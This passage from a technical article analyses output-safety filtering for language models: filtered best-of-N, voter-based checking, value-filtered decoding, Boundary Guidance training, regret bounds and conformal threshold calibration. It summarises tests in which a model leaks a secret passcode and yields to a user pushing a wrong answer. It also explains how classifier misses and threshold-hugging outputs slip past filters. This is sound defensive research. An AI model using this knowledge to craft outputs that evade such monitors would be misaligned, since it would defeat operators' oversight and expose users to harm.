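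The constraint also applies to the learned cost, so it can fail when the cost model is wrong. If the model halves every cost, the true average is twice the average measured in calibration, and the budget can appear to be met when it is not. Errors on particular outputs are harder to correct. Suppose the model gives safe outputs a cost of 0 and most unsafe outputs a cost of 1, but gives some unsafe outputs a cost of 0. No value of w penalises these missed outputs. When w is large enough, the system picks the output with the highest reward among those with a cost of 0. This is equivalent to filtered best-of-N, with the cost model's misses in place of the classifier's.

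Operators could also combine a filter with a penalty from a cost model. The cost model would act as a second check on outputs that the classifier missed, and would help to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

### Checking each output several times

Random choice and pessimistic sampling don't change κ, but adding checks before selection can lower it. If the checks err independently and an output must pass all of them, each added check that misses 10% of unsafe outputs cuts the number of misses to a tenth.

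*A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, by Watts and Sokol, combines repeated checking with regeneration. A language model proposes an output, and n copies of a checking model vote on it. The copies use the same prompt but sample their answers at random, so they can disagree. If at least k approve, the system returns the output. Otherwise the language model generates a new one. Setting k below n lets more safe outputs pass. In one of the paper's tasks, a single check approved 73% of good answers, so requiring five unanimous approvals would have rejected about four in five good answers.

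If all unsafe outputs have the same chance of approval, and all safe outputs share a higher one, the binomial distribution gives the pass rates for any n and k. The formulas for q and κ still apply. The average compute per approved output is the compute for one proposal and its n checks, divided by the pass rate. Watts and Sokol search for the n and k that reach a target failure rate with the least compute, and find that each tenfold reduction in that rate adds a roughly constant amount of compute.

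They tested the method on two narrow tasks. In the first, GPT-4o-mini solved a mathematics problem and then faced a scripted user who insisted on a wrong answer. It gave a wrong final answer 62% of the time. With six checks per answer, 15.6% of the returned answers were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost of a single unchecked answer. In the second task, GPT-3.5-turbo played a customer service agent with a secret passcode. It revealed the passcode in 11 of 50 unchecked replies (22%) and in 3.2% of replies that passed the checks.

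The paper states that an output needed four approvals out of six to pass, but its results fit a threshold of three better. For the mathematics task, its formula predicts 3.7% wrong answers with a threshold of four and 15.5% with three, and the paper reports a prediction of 15.5%. The share of answers that passed also matches a threshold of three.

In the passcode task, some unsafe replies were more convincing than others, so more of them passed. In the main test, 32 of the generator's 168 unsafe replies (19%) passed. If the checkers had been equally likely to approve every unsafe reply, at the 18.4% rate measured beforehand, only about 8% would have passed at least three of the six checks.

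An extreme case shows why shared errors stop the decline. Suppose a single check misses 10% of unsafe outputs in both columns, but in the last column 2% of unsafe outputs get past every check.

| Checks, all of which must approve | FNR, independent errors | FNR, 2% fool every check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% |

Watts and Sokol state that, with well-chosen n and k, the failure rate falls exponentially as computation increases if some safe output has a higher approval rate than every unsafe one. With many votes and a high threshold, the system mostly returns the kind of output that checkers approve most often. If that output is unsafe, more votes eventually make selection worse.

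No sample can confirm this condition. Watts and Sokol used 100 answers to estimate that the mathematics task could reach one failure in a trillion at about 109 times the cost of an unchecked answer, even after allowing for differences between answers. But if one answer in 10,000 were wrong and as convincing as a correct one, a sample of 100 would almost certainly contain no such answers, and they alone would keep the failure rate near one in 4,000. Watts and Sokol recommend careful calibration and testing before any high-stakes use.

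Assuming independent errors is also unrealistic for most safety filters. A classifier such as Llama Guard gives the same text the same score every time, so running it again won't catch an unsafe output it missed. Adding different classifiers can help, but models often make the same mistakes, as the eight judges of mathematics answers did.

### Filtering during generation

Rejecting complete outputs is wasteful if the model keeps producing unsafe ones. A filter can instead act while the model is writing. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, published such a method in May. It relies on a value function, which gives the probability that the finished output will be safe, given the prompt and the text so far. The model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. At every step, the algorithm does the following:

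1. Draw K candidate tokens from the model's usual distribution.
2. Estimate the value of the text with each candidate added.
3. Keep the first candidate whose value is at least c, a threshold chosen by the operator.
4. If all K fail, keep the one with the highest value.

With the true value function, this filter would reject every unsafe output at the final step for any c above zero, because a finished output has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if not. There would also always be an acceptable next token. The current value is the average over all possible next tokens, so at least one of them has a value at least as high. With a limited K, the algorithm might still fail to draw that token.

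The main theorem concerns safe outputs that the filter disturbs unnecessarily. Suppose the model would write 1,000 outputs to a prompt without the filter, 100 of them unsafe, and c is 0.3. When an output's value first falls below 0.3, its chance of ending up safe is below 30%. At least 70% of the outputs that ever fall below the threshold are therefore unsafe. Since there are only 100 unsafe outputs, at most 143 outputs fall below it, and at most 43 of those would have ended up safe. The filter disturbs at most 43 of the 900 safe outputs, or 4.8%. In general, if a share p of the model's outputs to a prompt is unsafe, the limit is

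share of safe outputs disturbed ≤ c/(1 − c) × p/(1 − p)

On a jailbreak with p = 60%, the same threshold gives a limit of 64%, so the guarantee is much weaker.

In practice, Einbinder and colleagues estimate the value with a small neural network that reads the language model's internal activations. The theorem doesn't hold for an estimate, so they choose c with conformal risk control, a calibration method that uses held-out safe outputs to guarantee that the expected rate of unnecessary interventions stays below a chosen level. The method gives no such guarantee for missed unsafe outputs.

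They compared value filtering, which blocks tokens whose value is below a threshold, with controlled decoding, which makes tokens more likely the higher their value. The table shows the share of outputs judged harmless and the intervention limit chosen for value filtering.

| Dataset | Unmodified model | Value filtering | Controlled decoding | Limit on disturbed safe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
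| HH-RLHF | 84% | 93.5% | 90.5% | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 93.5% | 79.5% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 92.5% | 88.5% | 65% |

The limits in the last column are very permissive, so the filter could alter a large share of safe outputs. Controlled decoding also ran at the mildest setting that Einbinder and colleagues tried elsewhere, because they matched the two methods on an estimated value threshold. Across a wider range of settings, value filtering stayed closer than controlled decoding to the unmodified model's answers at a given level of safety, and its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was similar or better.

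A further test added random errors to the value estimates. Value filtering remained safer than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons, including most of those with large errors. But each token got a new random error, so the errors partly cancel out over a long answer. A value model that overrates a whole category of harmful answers would make the same error throughout the answer.

The evaluation could not detect many of the harmful answers that the value model missed, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both supplied the safety labels for training that model and judged the final outputs. If Llama labels some harmful answers safe, the value model learns to allow them, and the evaluation counts them as successes.

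A pipeline could draw N complete outputs this way, then filter and rank them as usual. The outputs would still be independent of one another, so the earlier bounds would apply. Value filtering would lower p, the unsafe share before the final filter. But the remaining unsafe outputs would be those the value model missed, and if the final classifier tends to miss similar outputs, its FNR on them would be higher than before.

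### Training the generator to avoid the threshold

Developers can also train the generator to work better with the filter. If they reward it for outputs that pass, raising a safety score further above the threshold brings no extra reward. If the training also rewards helpfulness, and detailed answers to risky requests are more helpful but get lower safety scores, the generator gets the most reward by writing answers that barely pass.

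Outputs near the threshold are much more likely to be unsafe than the average accepted output. In the bell-curve example with an FNR of 10%, 3.4% of outputs scoring exactly at the threshold are unsafe for the medical question, compared with a κ of 0.2%. For the jailbreak, 72% are unsafe, compared with a κ of 13.6%. Training that moves outputs towards the threshold could therefore raise κ even if the classifier stays the same.

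Ball and Haupt propose Boundary Guidance, which rewards the generator for outputs whose safety scores stay away from the threshold. Their theorem assumes that the value of accepting an output never decreases as its safety score rises, that the value of rejecting it never decreases as the score falls, and that the two values are equal at the threshold. An output at the threshold is then worth no more to the whole system than an output with any other score, because accepting is worth at least as much above the threshold as at it, and rejecting is worth at least as much below the threshold as at it.

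The theorem allows ties, which matters for the value scale used here. If every refusal is worth 0, an output far below the threshold is worth as much as one at the threshold, so only movement towards clearly safe scores increases the value.

The training reward adds the distance from the threshold to a measure of quality:

training reward = quality score + |safety score − 0.5|

Ball and Haupt trained four models on 7,880 prompts, about half of them jailbreaks and most of the rest ordinary instructions. A Skywork reward model scored quality, and Llama Guard 2 scored safety. GPT-4.1 then rated what each system returned after filtering for harm (0 to 3) and helpfulness (1 to 4). The table also includes models trained on the quality score alone.

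| Model | Harm before training | Harm, Boundary Guidance | Harm, quality score only | Change in helpfulness with Boundary Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.15 | +0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.03 | +0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.11 | +0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

Harm fell for all four models, and the only loss of helpfulness was not statistically significant. However, training on the quality score alone reduced harm about as much for the three Qwen models, and the distance term clearly improved safety only for Gemma. For Qwen2.5-7B, training on the distance term alone was also enough, bringing harm down to 0.03.

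Several variations did worse:

- With the distance term alone, Qwen2.5-0.5B learned to refuse almost everything. Its helpfulness fell from 2.13 to 1.40.
- On openly harmful prompts, the three larger models became less helpful under the full reward. For Qwen2.5-14B the score fell from 2.89 to 2.56.
- With the smaller ShieldGemma-2B as the filter and the distance term alone, harm for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.46 to 0.11, but helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10.
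- A different training algorithm, PPO, produced no significant change in harm or helpfulness.
- When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the models trained on the distance term alone, harm still fell for all four, but helpfulness rose only for Qwen2.5-14B.

The experiments also do not test the original argument, because Ball and Haupt did not train a generator simply to pass the filter. The results show improvements over untrained models, but not that training simply to pass the filter would have been worse.

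Another variation shows that rewarding clearly unsafe outputs can increase harm. For prompts that a classifier flagged as unsafe, Ball and Haupt rewarded the generator for answers with low safety scores, reasoning that the filter would catch them more easily. The filter rejected many more outputs from Qwen2.5-7B, 360 instead of 88, but it missed enough other unsafe outputs that average harm rose from 0.19 to 0.29.

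Boundary Guidance could also make the remaining misses harder to catch. It rewards an unsafe output with a safety score of 0.99 as much as a safe output with the same score. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that training might produce more outputs on which the classifier is confidently wrong. All their tests screened only one output per prompt, so they don't show whether a reward model would rank such misses above safe alternatives.

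## From missed unsafe outputs to regret

Limiting missed unsafe outputs usually costs quality or causes more refusals. Regret weighs these losses against the harm from the misses that remain.

### The exact breakdown

A request ends in a refusal, an unsafe output or a safe output. If V is the value of the best safe choice, then

Regret = P(refusal) × V
 + P(unsafe returned) × (V − its quality + H)
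 + P(safe returned) × (V − its quality)

where "its quality" means the average true quality of the outputs in that group. This is an identity, so it holds for any selection method. Earlier calculations valued every unsafe output at −H. Here an unsafe output is worth its true quality minus H, because the published bounds credit it with its quality. In the three-class example, the change lowers the cost of returning an unsafe output from 0.8 + H to 0.6 + H.

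The refusal term grows when the classifier rejects safe outputs, but it can be large even if the classifier makes no mistakes. When all the candidates are unsafe, the classifier correctly rejects them, but the refusal adds V to the regret if the model would have produced a safe answer in a few more draws.

The unsafe term contributes to regret only when the classifier misses an unsafe output. The selection method then determines how often that output is returned, and errors in the reward model matter at this step.

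The safe term comes mostly from the reward model ranking a mediocre safe answer above a better one, but false positives can also add to it. If the classifier rejects the most detailed safe answers to a question about medication doses and accepts the vague ones, the pipeline doesn't refuse, but users get worse answers.

### Regret in the three-class example

In the three-class example, every safe output has a quality of 0.8, which equals V, so safe outputs add no regret. With one draw and H = 10, refusals add 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and unsafe outputs add 0.01 × 10.6 = 0.106. Total regret is about 0.59, and over 80% of it comes from refusals, even though the classifier never rejects a safe output.

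The table compares this with methods that draw many candidates and so almost never refuse. The shares of unsafe outputs for pessimistic sampling and plain ranking come from Wachi and colleagues' simulations at N = 8,192.

| Method | H = 0 | H = 10 | H = 40 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.49 |
| Random accepted output | 0.015 | 0.27 | 1.02 | 2.52 |
| Pessimistic sampling, β = 1 | 0.009 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 1.53 |
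| Filtered best-of-N | 0.60 | 10.6 | 40.6 | 100.6 |
| Always refusing | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Lowering H from 10 to 0 doesn't change the order of the four methods that draw outputs. Filtered best-of-N remains the worst of them because it nearly always returns a missed unsafe output, whose quality is 0.2 instead of 0.8. It is better than always refusing only when H is below about 0.2.

One draw has lower regret than a random accepted output once H exceeds about 31, but only because it refuses 60% of the time. At that point, always refusing has lower regret than either. Pessimistic sampling has lower regret than always refusing until H reaches about 52.

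Filtered best-of-N does much better with fewer candidates. At H = 10, its regret falls from 0.59 with one candidate to about 0.23 with seven, then rises to 1.5 with a hundred and 7.3 with a thousand. Up to seven candidates, refusing less often lowers regret more than returning more unsafe outputs raises it. After that, there are hardly any refusals left to avoid, so the additional unsafe outputs increase regret.

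Ranking would help more if the safe outputs differed in quality. If half of them had a quality of 0.6 instead, V would still be 0.8, but a random choice would lose another 0.10 on average, raising its regret at H = 10 from 0.27 to 0.36. A reward model that could pick out the better half without favouring missed outputs would recover that loss.

### Regret for best-of-N without a filter

Huang and colleagues prove that regret can fall and then rise as N increases, even without a safety filter. Their definition of regret includes lost quality but not harm.

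The reward model's error on a given prompt, ε_r², is the average squared difference between its score and the true quality of the language model's outputs.

Regret here is defined relative to a comparator, which can be any rule for choosing outputs. How hard the comparator is to match depends on its coverage coefficient, C. As with pessimistic sampling, C is an average squared weight, but these weights compare the rule with all of the model's outputs instead of only the accepted ones. A comparator that picks randomly from the best 1% of outputs has C = 100.

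No selection method can guarantee low regret against a comparator with high C. For any method and any C of at least 16 that the model's distribution allows, there is a problem on which

regret ≥ ¼√(C·ε_r²)

A reward model can have a small average error and still be very wrong on rare outputs. If ε_r is 0.1, the reward model could be wrong by a full point on 1% of outputs and exactly right on the rest. When C is 100, the comparator could return exactly those outputs. The lower bound is then 0.25, and drawing more samples can't reduce it because the reward model gives the same wrong scores each time.

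For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues also prove an upper bound. If R is the top of the quality scale and N is large enough relative to C, then, up to a constant factor,

regret ≤ R·C·log(R/ε_r)/N + √(N·ε_r²)

The term with N in the denominator accounts for the risk that no candidate is as good as the comparator's choice, and it shrinks as N grows. The square-root term accounts for errors in the reward model. Best-of-N can return a rare output up to N times as often as the model samples it, so an error on that output can count up to N times as much as it does in the average over the model's samples.

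Suppose R = 1, C = 16, ε_r = 0.01 and the unknown constant is 1. The upper bound on regret for best-of-N is 0.84 at N = 100, reaches its lowest value of about 0.37 at N = 600, and exceeds 1 at N = 10,000, where it is uninformative. The lower bound, which applies to every method, is 0.01 for the same values, far below the upper bound.

Part of that gap is a real weakness of best-of-N. With the best choice of N, its upper bound shrinks like ε_r^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, while the general lower bound shrinks like ε_r. Huang and colleagues construct problems on which best-of-N does no better than the ε_r^(2/3) rate. They also construct problems on which its regret grows like √(N·ε_r²), so the rise with N is not just an artefact of the proof.

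Best-of-N does better if no output is much more likely under the comparator than under the model. With a well-chosen N, its regret then shrinks in proportion to ε_r, up to logarithmic factors. This covers tasks where answers are either right or wrong and the comparator picks randomly among the right ones.

The pessimistic method achieves the better rate without that condition. For a suitable β and every sufficiently large N, its regret is at most a constant times √(C·ε_r²), which matches the lower bound. But the right β depends on C and ε_r, which the operator doesn't know.

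Huang and colleagues ranked 8,192 answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, to grade-school mathematics problems. With the weakest reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with unranked answers, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N gained 13.1% and the pessimistic method 12.4%. The comparison favours the pessimistic method because they reported its results at the best β but kept N fixed for best-of-N.

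Aminian and colleagues derive an upper bound for best-of-N that does not grow with N. The two results are compatible because this bound uses the reward model's largest error on any output instead of its average error, so rare mistakes count in full even when N is small. If the largest error is small, sampling more candidates can't lower quality much. But verifying that the largest error is small would require checking every output the model could produce. The bound also doesn't apply to the three-class example, where normally distributed errors have no upper limit.

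### Optimal transport and the ROC curve

Huang and colleagues' bounds describe errors in the reward model, whereas *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* analyses errors in a filter that gives yes-or-no verdicts. The paper sets quality to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If we replace "correct" with "safe", regret becomes the comparator's share of safe outputs minus the method's.

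Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost. Here the cost is the smallest share of the model's outputs that a method would have to replace to match the comparator. Let s be the share of outputs that are safe, and suppose the comparator is the best rule whose coverage coefficient is at most L. Then

transport cost = min(1 − s, √(s(1 − s)(L − 1)))

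At L = 1, the comparator is the unmodified model, so the cost is zero. For L ≥ 1/s, the comparator returns only safe outputs and the cost is 1 − s.

The filter's accuracy enters through Youden's index, J = 1 − FPR − FNR, which is the height of the chosen threshold's point above the diagonal of the ROC curve. For rejection methods that keep their own coverage coefficient within L,

regret = transport cost × (1 − αJ)

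where α depends on s, L and the pass rate q. When L is below both 1/s and 1/q, α is √(s(1 − s)/(q(1 − q))). When L is above both, α is s/q.

The table applies the formula to the jailbreak from the earlier bell-curve example, for which 60% of outputs are unsafe.

| Coverage limit L | Regret, FNR 10% and FPR 5% | Regret, FNR 1% and FPR 27% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.6% | 7.9% |
| 2 | 7.9% | 11.2% |
| 2.5 | 13.6% | 13.7% |
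| 3.4 or more | 13.6% | 2.0% |

The more lenient filter has the higher J (0.85 against 0.72) and does better at low limits, but the stricter filter does far better at high limits, where regret levels off at κ, the contamination rate of the accepted outputs. An operator who mainly wants to avoid unsafe outputs would choose the wrong filter by relying on J alone, because J gives FNR and FPR equal weight.

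Regret rises at low limits because the comparator improves faster than the method. At L = 1.5, the lenient filter's regret is only 5.6%, but about 31% of the outputs it returns are unsafe. To stay within the limit, the method must sometimes return outputs that the filter rejected, and these make up about a fifth of what it returns. That may be reasonable for a mathematics tutor, but a safety pipeline would refuse instead. The plateau at κ is therefore the relevant part of the analysis for safety, because it applies to drawing outputs until one passes.

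Experiments with two Qwen3 models, averaged over 5,000 runs, closely followed the predicted curves. They tested correctness verifiers and didn't use a reward model to rank the accepted answers, so they don't show what happens when the ranking favours unsafe outputs that the classifier missed.

### A regret bound for pessimistic sampling

Wachi and colleagues combine both kinds of error in a bound for pessimistic sampling after a filter. Their comparator can be any rule that returns only truly safe outputs. Let C be its coverage coefficient relative to all of the model's outputs. Let C_a be the coefficient relative to accepted outputs, after removing anything the filter would reject from the comparator's choices. ε is the classifier's root-mean-square error, and ε_r is now the reward model's root-mean-square error over accepted outputs, after clipping. With R again as the top of the quality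 scale, the loss of true quality is at most

(β/2)(C_a − 1) + ε_r(√C_a + √(1 + span/β)) + R·√C·ε/(1 − b)

In the three-class example, a natural comparator is a random safe output. With β = 1, a reward span of 4 and R = 0.8, the parts of the bound are:

| Part of the bound | Source of the loss | Value |
|---|---|---|
| (β/2)(C_a − 1) | Pessimistic sampling concentrates less than the comparator | 0.01 |
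| ε_r√C_a | Reward errors on outputs the comparator would return | 0.23 |
| ε_r√(1 + span/β) | Reward errors on outputs the method returns | 0.51 |
| R·√C·ε/(1 − b) | Safe outputs that the filter rejects | 0.66 |

The total is about 1.4, while the actual loss of quality is 0.009. In this example, the bound is useless because no method can lose more than 0.8 of quality.

A smaller β helps the method match a strong comparator but exposes it to larger reward errors. If the comparator returned only the best 1% of accepted outputs, the value in the first row would be 49.5 at β = 1. The bound therefore guarantees little against such a comparator unless β is very small and the reward model is very accurate.

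The filter's part of the bound follows from its false positives:

1. A safe output has a true safety value of 1. If the filter rejects it, its score is below b, so the classifier's error on it is more than 1 − b.
2. The share of draws that are safe but rejected is therefore at most ε²/(1 − b)².
3. The comparator may return these outputs more often than the model samples them. Its chance of returning one is at most √C times the square root of that share, or √C·ε/(1 − b).
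4. Losing such an output costs at most R.

In the example, the filter rejects no safe outputs, so the actual loss from such rejections is zero. The bound still gives 0.66 because ε combines all the classifier's errors. About three quarters of ε² comes from missed unsafe outputs, but the calculation treats all of it as if it came from rejected safe ones.

The theorem describes the limit of many samples, so it has no term for refusals caused by drawing too few samples. An operator with a small N would have to account for these refusals separately.

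### Adding the harm of missed outputs

The bound leaves out H, so it can miss a great deal. In the two-output construction from the section on ranking, both outputs have a true quality of 0, so filtered best-of-N loses no quality even when it almost always returns the unsafe one.

To include harm, an operator can add H times a separate limit on the chance of returning an unsafe output. For pessimistic sampling, Wachi and colleagues prove that

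P(unsafe returned) ≤ ε²/(b²q) + (ε/b)√(span/(βq))

The first part is the average-error bound on κ, and the second limits how far pessimistic sampling can raise the unsafe share above κ. In the three-class example, the limit is 45%, while the actual share is 1.5%. With H = 10, the combined bound on regret is 1.4 + 4.5 = 5.9, about 37 times the actual regret of 0.16.

The two bounds respond to the threshold in opposite ways. The filter's part of the quality bound divides ε by 1 − b, so it grows without limit as b approaches 1. The limit on unsafe outputs divides by b, so it becomes useless as b approaches 0. In the three-class example, every threshold above 0.05 and up to 0.90 accepts exactly the same outputs, which makes it possible to see the effect of b on the bounds alone:

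| Threshold b | Bound on the loss from rejected safe outputs | Limit on the unsafe share | Actual unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 100% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 76% | 1.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 45% | 1.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.32 | 39% | 1.5% |

The pipeline behaves identically in all four rows. An operator who chose b by minimising the combined bound at H = 10 would set it to about 0.84 and keep every missed unsafe output. Setting b to 0.95 would remove them all without rejecting any safe outputs, but an operator can't tell this from the bounds, because they use only the average error, not the scores themselves.

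With a real classifier, a stricter threshold would also lower q, so raising b can make both bounds worse at once.

Current guard models are too inaccurate for the bound on rejected safe outputs to be useful at strict thresholds. Lek and colleagues measured an average ε² of 0.098 for Llama Guard 3, which gives an ε of about 0.31. At b = 0.95, the bound would be more than six times R even for a comparator with C = 1, the lowest possible value. Lowering the bound to R would require an ε² of 0.0025, about one-fortieth of the measured value.

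### What an operator can and cannot measure

An operator knows b, β, N and the reward span, and can estimate q by counting accepted outputs. The other quantities in the bounds are much harder to obtain. Measuring ε requires true safety labels, and measuring ε_r requires true quality ratings. C depends on how often the model produces the outputs the comparator would choose, and identifying those requires knowing which outputs are safe and which are best.

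The bounds also apply to one prompt at a time, so an average ε over a test set doesn't give the ε for a new prompt. Huang and colleagues similarly point out that an operator may be unable to tell at what N a given prompt's regret starts to rise.

The exact breakdown is easier to use than the bounds. An operator can run a pipeline on a sample of prompts, count the refusals, and have people label the returned outputs as safe or unsafe and rate their quality. These measurements supply every term except V, which cancels out when two pipelines are compared on the same prompts. If refusals are valued at 0 and unsafe outputs at their quality minus H, the pipeline with the higher average value has the lower regret.

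That comparison still depends on labels for rare events and on the choice of H. Suppose one pipeline returns unsafe outputs on 0.1% of requests and another on 0.2%, but the second pipeline's answers score 0.05 higher on average, counting refusals as 0. The second has lower regret if H is below 50. To tell whether the unsafe rates really differ, the operator would need tens of thousands of labelled outputs from each pipeline.

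## Choosing the threshold: refusals against unsafe selections

With the classifier fixed, the threshold b is the easiest setting for an operator to change. A stricter b rejects more unsafe outputs but also more safe ones, so the best b depends on how the harm from a missed unsafe output compares with the value of an answer.

### The rule for a single candidate

Suppose the model draws one output, and let u be the probability that an output with its safety score is unsafe. A safe answer is worth v, an unsafe one −H and a refusal 0. Accepting the output is worth (1 − u)v − uH on average, which is above zero when

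u < v/(v + H)

With v = 1 and H = 99, the filter should accept an output only if its chance of being unsafe is below 1%. If a refusal itself does harm c, the limit becomes (v + c)/(v + H). For example, leaving a patient's question about a drug interaction unanswered might do as much harm as a safe answer would do good. Then c = 1, and the limit doubles to 2%.

Statisticians call the option to abstain from answering the reject option. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) traces the rule for using it to work by Chow in 1970: when the risk of each answer is known, the best policy is to answer below a fixed level of risk and abstain above it.

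If the safety score were an accurate probability of being safe, the operator could set b to H/(v + H), or 0.99 here. The guard models described earlier are too poorly calibrated for that, so the operator has to label a sample of outputs, estimate the unsafe share at each score, and set b where that share crosses 1%.

The limit applies to outputs at the threshold, not to the average accepted output. In the bell-curve example, the 1% rule gives an FNR of 4.4% and an FPR of 11% on the medical question, and the contamination rate κ is only 0.1%. If an operator loosened the filter until κ reached 1%, half of the unsafe outputs would get through, and outputs just above the threshold would be unsafe 60% of the time. Every 99 safe answers, worth 1 each, would come with one unsafe output worth −99, so the system would be worth no more than one that always refuses.

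The right threshold also differs between prompts. On the jailbreak, meeting the same 1% rule requires an FNR of 0.08% and rejects 60% of safe outputs. Suppose the operator calibrates the scores on a mixture of 99 medical questions to one jailbreak and applies the rule to the mixture. At the resulting threshold, a jailbreak output has a 36% chance of being unsafe, because the scores are calibrated on average over the mixture but not for jailbreaks.

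### How the best threshold changes with N

When the system samples only one candidate, rejecting a safe output means refusing the request. With several candidates, another may pass, so a false positive is less likely to cause a refusal and the operator can set a stricter threshold b. The table shows the best threshold for the medical question at H = 99, assuming the system picks at random among the accepted outputs.

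| N | FNR | FPR | Requests refused | Unsafe outputs returned | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 11% | 12.8% | 0.088% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 19% | 4.3% | 0.049% | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.7% | 32% | 1.2% | 0.021% | 0.97 |
| 16 | 0.05% | 64% | 0.1% | 0.003% | 0.996 |

At N = 16 the filter discards almost two thirds of safe outputs, yet hardly any user sees a refusal.

The improvement depends on whether the classifier can separate the remaining unsafe outputs from safe ones. If 2% of unsafe outputs score exactly like safe ones, κ on the medical question can't fall below 0.04% at any threshold, which at H = 99 reduces the value of every answer by about 4%. In that case, making b stricter past a certain point only adds refusals.

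When the operator ranks outputs by reward, the best b also depends on how the reward model scores the unsafe outputs that the filter missed. If it scores them above safe outputs, a larger N raises the unsafe share of selections at any given b, and the operator may need a smaller N as well as a stricter filter. If it scores safe outputs higher, ranking makes unsafe selections less likely. No formula for the best b covers both cases, so the operator has to find it by measurement.

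### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a method for choosing a threshold from labelled data with a guarantee that holds however inaccurate the scores are. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, apply it to an agent that operates a phone by tapping and typing. One model proposes each action, a second estimates the risk of harm, and the phone carries out the action only if the risk is below a threshold. In the terms used here, their procedure is:

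1. Collect n outputs of the kind the filter will see, and label each as safe or unsafe. This is the calibration set.
2. For a given b, assign each output a loss of 1 if it is unsafe and passes the filter, and 0 otherwise.
3. Choose the most lenient b that satisfies

(total loss + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the operator's target. With 1,000 outputs and a target of 1%, the rule allows nine accepted unsafe outputs. A target of 0.1% allows none, and with fewer than 999 outputs no threshold satisfies it.

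The rule guarantees that the next output has at most a probability α of being both unsafe and accepted, averaged over the possible calibration sets. This requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the n calibration outputs and the new one is equally likely. Suppose the operator could see the new output's label and chose b using all n + 1 outputs. The new output would be no more likely than any other to be a miss, so its expected loss would be the average loss, which the rule keeps at or below α. But the operator can't see that label, so the formula adds 1, the worst possible loss. This makes b at least as strict as it would be if the operator knew the label. The guarantee therefore also requires monotonicity, which means that a stricter b never increases any output's loss.

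The loss can also reflect severity, as long as it has an upper limit. If the worst output causes 1,000 units of harm and the operator wants expected harm below 0.1 units per output, dividing both by 1,000 gives an α of 0.01%, which requires a calibration set of at least 9,999 outputs.

The guarantee from Feng and colleagues limits η, the share of draws that are unsafe and accepted, not κ. Their formula counts harmful executed actions as a share of all proposed actions, including the blocked ones. With a target of 1%, if only a fifth of proposed actions pass, up to 5% of the actions the phone carries out could be harmful, though Feng and colleagues suggest that at most 1% will be.

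Exchangeability is also hard to satisfy. The actions in one phone session depend on each other, so Feng and colleagues keep whole segments of a session together when they split their data. When the mix of apps changes, they give more weight to calibration examples from apps that have become more common. This corrects for a change the operator can measure, but not for a new kind of harmful action.

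The same method can limit the loss of good answers instead. *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) applies it to systems that answer open-ended questions by sampling several answers and filtering out the doubtful ones. SAFER first finds the smallest number of samples that includes a correct answer often enough, using an exact confidence limit for a proportion. If no number up to a fixed cap is enough, the system abstains. It then sets the filter so that it rarely removes every correct answer from a set that had one. On TriviaQA, with both error targets at 5%, the combined limit was 9.75%, and the measured error rates for five models were between 7.7% and 8.9%.

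An operator could adapt this to cap unnecessary refusals. But a filter has only one threshold, so if the operator sets it to meet a limit on refusals, the classifier's ROC curve determines the fraction of unsafe outputs the filter misses.

### Why calibrating single outputs fails after ranking

In the three-class example, 1% of draws are unsafe and accepted at b = 0.8, so that threshold would meet a 2% target on a large calibration set of single outputs. With the same threshold, filtered best-of-N returns an unsafe output 14% of the time at N = 100 and 69% of the time at N = 1,000. The returned output is selected for its high reward-model score, so it isn't exchangeable with the calibration outputs and the guarantee doesn't cover it.

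Calibrating the threshold on single outputs to a target of α/N would work for every ranking, because the miss rate after selection is at most Nη, where η is the miss rate for single outputs. But for N = 100 and a final target of α = 0.1%, the single-output target is 0.001%, which takes about 100,000 labelled outputs without a miss.

Calibrating on the returned outputs seems the obvious alternative, but it runs into a different problem. Suppose a prompt has three candidates:

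| Candidate | Truth | Safety score | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safe | 0.96 | 9 |
| B | Unsafe | 0.98 | 7 |
| C | Safe | 0.99 | 4 |

At b = 0.95 all three pass and the system returns A, which is safe. At b = 0.97 the filter removes A, and the system returns B, which is unsafe. At b = 0.985 it returns C, and above 0.99 it refuses. Making the filter stricter has replaced a safe answer with an unsafe one. The loss therefore rises from 0 to 1 before falling back to 0, so the proof of conformal risk control no longer applies.

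In practice, the classifier may often rank useful answers below unsafe ones. For example, a detailed and useful answer about a dangerous chemical may get a lower safety score than an unsafe answer in bland wording, and a stricter filter would then remove the useful answer first.

A higher threshold can also make a wrong selection more likely when the system picks at random among accepted outputs instead of ranking them. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem. If three outputs pass and one is wrong, the chance of returning it is a third. If a slightly higher threshold removes one of the correct outputs, the chance rises to a half.

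### Calibrating the whole pipeline

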